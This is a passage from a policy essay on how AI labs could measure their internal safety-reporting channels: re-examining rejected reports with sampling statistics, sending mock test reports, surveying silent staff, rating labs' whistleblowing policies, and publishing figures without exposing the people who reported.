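| Higher substantiation rate | Close doubtful reports for lack of information, so that they drop out of the calculation |
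| Faster closure | Accept the accused team's explanation |

A lab can still use the figures to decide where to look. For example, if reports from one team stop after a new manager arrives, the lab should find out why.

### Re-examining closed reports

A police inspection in England and Wales offers a precedent for checking reports that an office has turned away. In 2014 the police inspectorate, HMIC, examined over 8,000 reports of crime and estimated in *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* that forces had failed to record 19 percent of crimes. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and found 664, or one in five, wrong, as the news site Public Sector Executive reported. More than 200 of the 664 concerned rapes. Forces could not have detected these errors from their own totals, because each wrong cancellation made crime look lower.

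An AI lab can do the same with the reports its reviewer rejected. Someone outside the reviewer's team picks a random sample, hides the original decisions and mixes in some reports that went forward. A second reader then decides which ones deserved an investigation, and the lab counts how often the two readers disagree.

A clean result from a small sample proves less than it seems to. The invented lab's reviewer rejected 476 reports after the campaign. Suppose the lab re-examines 24 of them, or 5 percent, and finds no mistakes. If the reviewer had wrongly rejected a share e of the whole pile, the chance of drawing n reports without finding a mistake would be roughly

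(1 − e)^n

This chance falls to 5 percent when e is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. So after 24 clean re-examinations, the true error rate could still be about 12 percent, which would mean errors in more than 50 reports.

To show that the error rate was no higher than about 1 percent, the lab would need to re-examine about 300 reports and find no mistakes. That figure assumes a very large pile of reports, and in a pile of only 476, about 215 would be enough. If the lab re-examined 24 reports and found two mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 8 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 27 percent.

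A small sample can more easily show that a screen is bad than that it is good. *Police watchdog finds widespread failings remain in sex crime recording* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2014) reports that HMIC reviewed 29 decisions to cancel a rape record in Cleveland, England, and found only 17 correct. With 12 of the 29 decisions wrong, the sample is large enough to show that the force has a problem.

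The lab also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Its 476 rejected reports include only 0.5 serious ones on average, so a yearly sample of 24 would find a serious one about once in 40 years. Counting the reports that the reviewer rejected without checking a log or date the reporter named is more useful. Those mistakes are probably much more common, and they can make the lab miss a serious report.

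One person could reread all 476 reports in about three weeks, so the lab could use its random sample for closer checks. A technical reviewer would compare each sampled report with the logs.

A reviewer can record the wrong decision about a warning even when someone has dealt with the danger. Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?* points out that the police may have investigated a claim even if they wrongly cancelled its record. A lab's second reader should therefore record separately whether the reviewer broke the rules and whether a danger remained unaddressed.

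Re-examination also misses reports that nobody entered into the system. When inspectors sampled the electronic mailboxes that Cleveland's police used for abuse and sexual-offence cases, they found unrecorded crimes that the force's own audits would not have caught. A lab should likewise sample the safety questions that employees send to managers and shared inboxes.

### Sending test reports

A lab can check whether the channel works at all by sending a monthly test message, like the inquiries Soltes sent to company hotlines. It has to send an invented but realistic warning to learn whether the reviewer can recognise a danger.

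For example, an internal auditor or an outside firm could file a mock report that a safety test ended early, and point to logs prepared for the exercise. One director should know about the exercise and have the power to stop it. The tester then records how soon the office replied, how urgent the reviewer thought the report was, whether a technical expert opened the logs, and whether the team it concerned heard about it. The report should not accuse a real person, and the exercise should end before anyone delays a launch.

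Small samples are a problem here too. An office that handles ten out of ten test reports correctly could still mishandle up to 26 percent in the long run. Thirty correct results would lower that limit to about 10 percent. But if the lab ran thirty tests a year and received only five serious reports, reviewers would usually be right to assume that an alarming report was a test. Three or four tests a year would be safer.

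Reviewers can practise more often on old reports with the names removed and outcomes the lab already knows. This adds nothing to the live queue, but people tend to read more carefully when they know it is an exercise. Neither method shows whether a frightened employee would have written to the channel.

### Asking who stayed silent

To find dangers that nobody reported, a lab has to ask its employees. A useful survey asks the same person whether she saw a danger and whether she told anyone. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. It found that 28 percent of employees had seen AI tools at work produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and that three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour. These could be different people, so the figures don't show how many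 dangers went unreported. The respondents also worked in ordinary workplaces, not AI labs.

A lab could ask four questions:

- In the past year, did you see something at work that you thought was a serious safety danger?
- Did you tell anyone who could act on it?
- If you did not, what stopped you?
- If you did, what changed?

Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 employees answer a survey about whether they have seen a danger and reported it. Thirty saw a danger, and 12 of those told nobody, so 40 percent of those who saw one kept quiet. The 400 who didn't answer may be more afraid. If 20 of them saw a danger and 16 kept quiet, the true figure is 28 out of 50, or 56 percent. The lab should therefore always publish the response rate with the result.

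The survey measures willingness to report better than it measures the number of missed dangers. The 12 employees who stayed silent might all have seen the same problem, and some might have been mistaken about it.

Their reasons may be the most useful part. AIWI's *AI Companies* relays a former insider's account that managers automatically learned which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing. An employee in AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, rather than dismissal. The lab would not find either fear in its case files.

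An outside organisation should run the survey and should not publish results for small teams. The survey's final page should link to the anonymous channel, because someone who has just admitted keeping quiet may be ready to report.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70 percent of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A lab with 1,000 employees could meet that standard even if 300 were afraid to raise concerns, including everyone who tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The lab should therefore look separately at the answers from its safety staff, if the group is large enough to keep individual answers anonymous.

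### Tracing incidents back to earlier warnings

After an incident, an investigator can look for people who foresaw it. The SEC's Inspector General did this after Madoff confessed and found six substantive complaints. After the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator could have searched OpenAI's reports, chat messages and engineering tickets for earlier worries about the test environment, then interviewed the people who maintained it.

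| What the investigator finds | What the lab should repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the danger | Its testing and monitoring |
| Somebody noticed and kept quiet | Protection and trust |
| Somebody reported it and the reviewer rejected the report | The screen |
| Managers received the warning and did nothing | The channel's access to people with authority |

Hindsight can make a vague message look like a clear warning. The investigator should therefore also count similar messages about systems where nothing went wrong. If 4 messages preceded the break-in and 80 similar ones were followed by no incident, about one in 20 was a real warning. A reviewer could reasonably have doubted any one of them, but each would have been worth checking at the invented lab's threshold of one chance in 2,000.

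A lab has too few serious incidents to learn much from them alone, so it should also trace near misses, such as a shortened test that somebody noticed and restarted the day before launch. People won't admit that they knew about a problem and kept quiet unless the lab promises not to punish them for it.

### Comparing internal reports with those that went outside

When a concern reaches a regulator, a court or the press, the lab can check whether anyone had raised it internally and, if so, why the office closed the report. AIWI has collected 22 whistleblower cases from seven AI and technology companies. In 16 of them, according to AIWI's announcement, anonymous insiders spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI observes that in most of the cases people raised the concern internally first, and usually went outside after the internal route failed.

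These cases do not show how often internal channels fail, because people have little reason to call a journalist about a problem their company has fixed. If eight concerns in the press had begun as internal reports, the companies might have failed 8 out of 10 people who reported concerns, or 8 out of 800.

A company making this comparison could easily turn it into a hunt for the journalist's source, so a board committee or an outside law firm should make the comparison instead, matching reports by subject without seeing who made them. The company also won't know about many reports to regulators. A regulator can supply this missing information by asking each person who reports to it whether they told the company first and what happened next.

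### What outsiders can see now

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, from July 2026, scores nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points. The table shows the average scores from this edition and the previous one.

| Company | Previous edition | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
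| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In July all nine companies scored zero both for measuring how well their channels work and for having an independent body certify them. However, the institute also gives a zero when it finds no information. That probably explains why OpenAI, Google and Meta each fell from 10 to 0 for two-way anonymous messaging, since all three are unlikely to have switched it off between editions.

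Some of the evidence is self-reported. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google all said that their whistleblowing staff could bring in outside experts without approval, but only one reported a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval.

A good written policy does not show that employees use or trust the channel. Meta's average more than doubled between the two editions, but the institute thinks the company's treatment of critics undermines the score. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director who wrote a critical book, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches her non-disparagement agreement.

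The institute tries to capture such behaviour in a separate indicator, which covers dismissals, leaks and confidentiality agreements. It found no public record of whistleblower incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, whose policies scored zero or close to it. Employees there may have had nothing to report, or may have been afraid to speak. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't include OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers that autumn.

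AIWI rates companies only on how much they disclose. A company at Level 0 says that it has a policy, one at Level 1 publishes the policy, and one at Level 2 also publishes evidence of how well the system works. Of the six companies AIWI rates, only OpenAI is at Level 1 and none is at Level 2. AIWI puts Anthropic at Level 0, although Anthropic has published its policy on reporting RSP breaches. The rating may be out of date, or AIWI may consider that policy too narrow. AIWI acknowledges that a company could reach Level 2 by publishing terrible results. Outsiders would at least know about those results.

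AIWI is also running an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them from doing so and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

The survey should reveal barriers that companies don't know about, but it cannot show how common they are, because respondents choose to take part and don't have to name their employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but elsewhere on the same page it promises to collect no metadata. This contradiction may deter nervous employees from responding.

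From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about reports from covered employees, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law). The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or a reporting employee's confidentiality.

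The attorney general's report only has to cover employee reports that the office has reviewed, so a backlog could make the total look small. The clause does not cover breaches reported by other employees, or concerns that people raised only with their company. It also doesn't require the office to state the number of covered employees or what happened after each report, so readers won't be able to tell whether the number of disclosures is high or low.

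California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a separate yearly report on critical safety incidents. If it describes several incidents in a year when no employee warned the attorney general, legislators should ask whether anyone inside the companies had foreseen them. Outsiders probably won't be able to match warnings to incidents, because both offices will publish only combined figures, but the offices could do it privately.

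### Figures a lab could publish

AI companies could publish more than this. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are open about their internal systems, for example by publishing yearly whistleblowing statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published figures on their cases. By contrast, AIWI noted in January 2026 that OpenAI's policy contains no information about performance indicators or regular reporting on the channel.

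The following six figures would tell outsiders more than a count of reports. The results are invented and cover three years.

| Figure | Example | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate concerns raised, not counting duplicates | About 500 | A sudden fall may mean fear |
| Urgent reports that received a decision on safeguards within a day | 85% | Warnings arrive too late to affect launches |
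| Rejected reports re-examined, and mistakes found | 650 and 20 | The screen is careless or too strict |
| Test reports sent, and number handled correctly | 12 and 10 | Reviewers do not recognise dangers |
| Employees who saw a danger and told nobody, with the survey's response rate | 40%, with 60% responding | Staff are afraid or expect no action |
| Named reporters who left within a year, compared with similar colleagues | 14% and 11% | The company may be retaliating |

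If the lab had 60 named reporters, a 14 percent departure rate would mean about eight departures, while their colleagues' rate would predict six or seven. One or two extra departures could easily be chance. A rise in mistakes found may also mean that the second reader has become more thorough. An outside auditor should check the calculations, because the company has an interest in the results.

Small counts can expose reporters. A lab might publish that it received 21 safety reports, with 10 about cyberattacks, 8 about loss of control and "fewer than 5" about biological weapons. Anyone can subtract 18 from 21 and learn that 3 were about biological weapons. If only six people test the model's biological capabilities, their manager has good reason to think that some of them reported. The lab should merge the two smallest categories or leave out the breakdown.

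Frequent updates create a similar risk. If the total rises from 40 to 41 in the month after an argument about a launch, colleagues may guess who filed the extra report. A lab can make such guesses harder by publishing once a year, rounding the totals and combining several years.

These precautions also hide the information outsiders most want, because the invented lab receives only four or five serious reports a year. The lab could publish a range for the number of serious reports and give the exact number to the board's safety committee and the outside auditor. SB 53 requires quarterly updates to directors, which LawAI describes as a way to oversee the channel itself. Each update could include the results of re-examinations and test reports, and the directors could ask why a serious report was delayed or why a reviewer rejected it.
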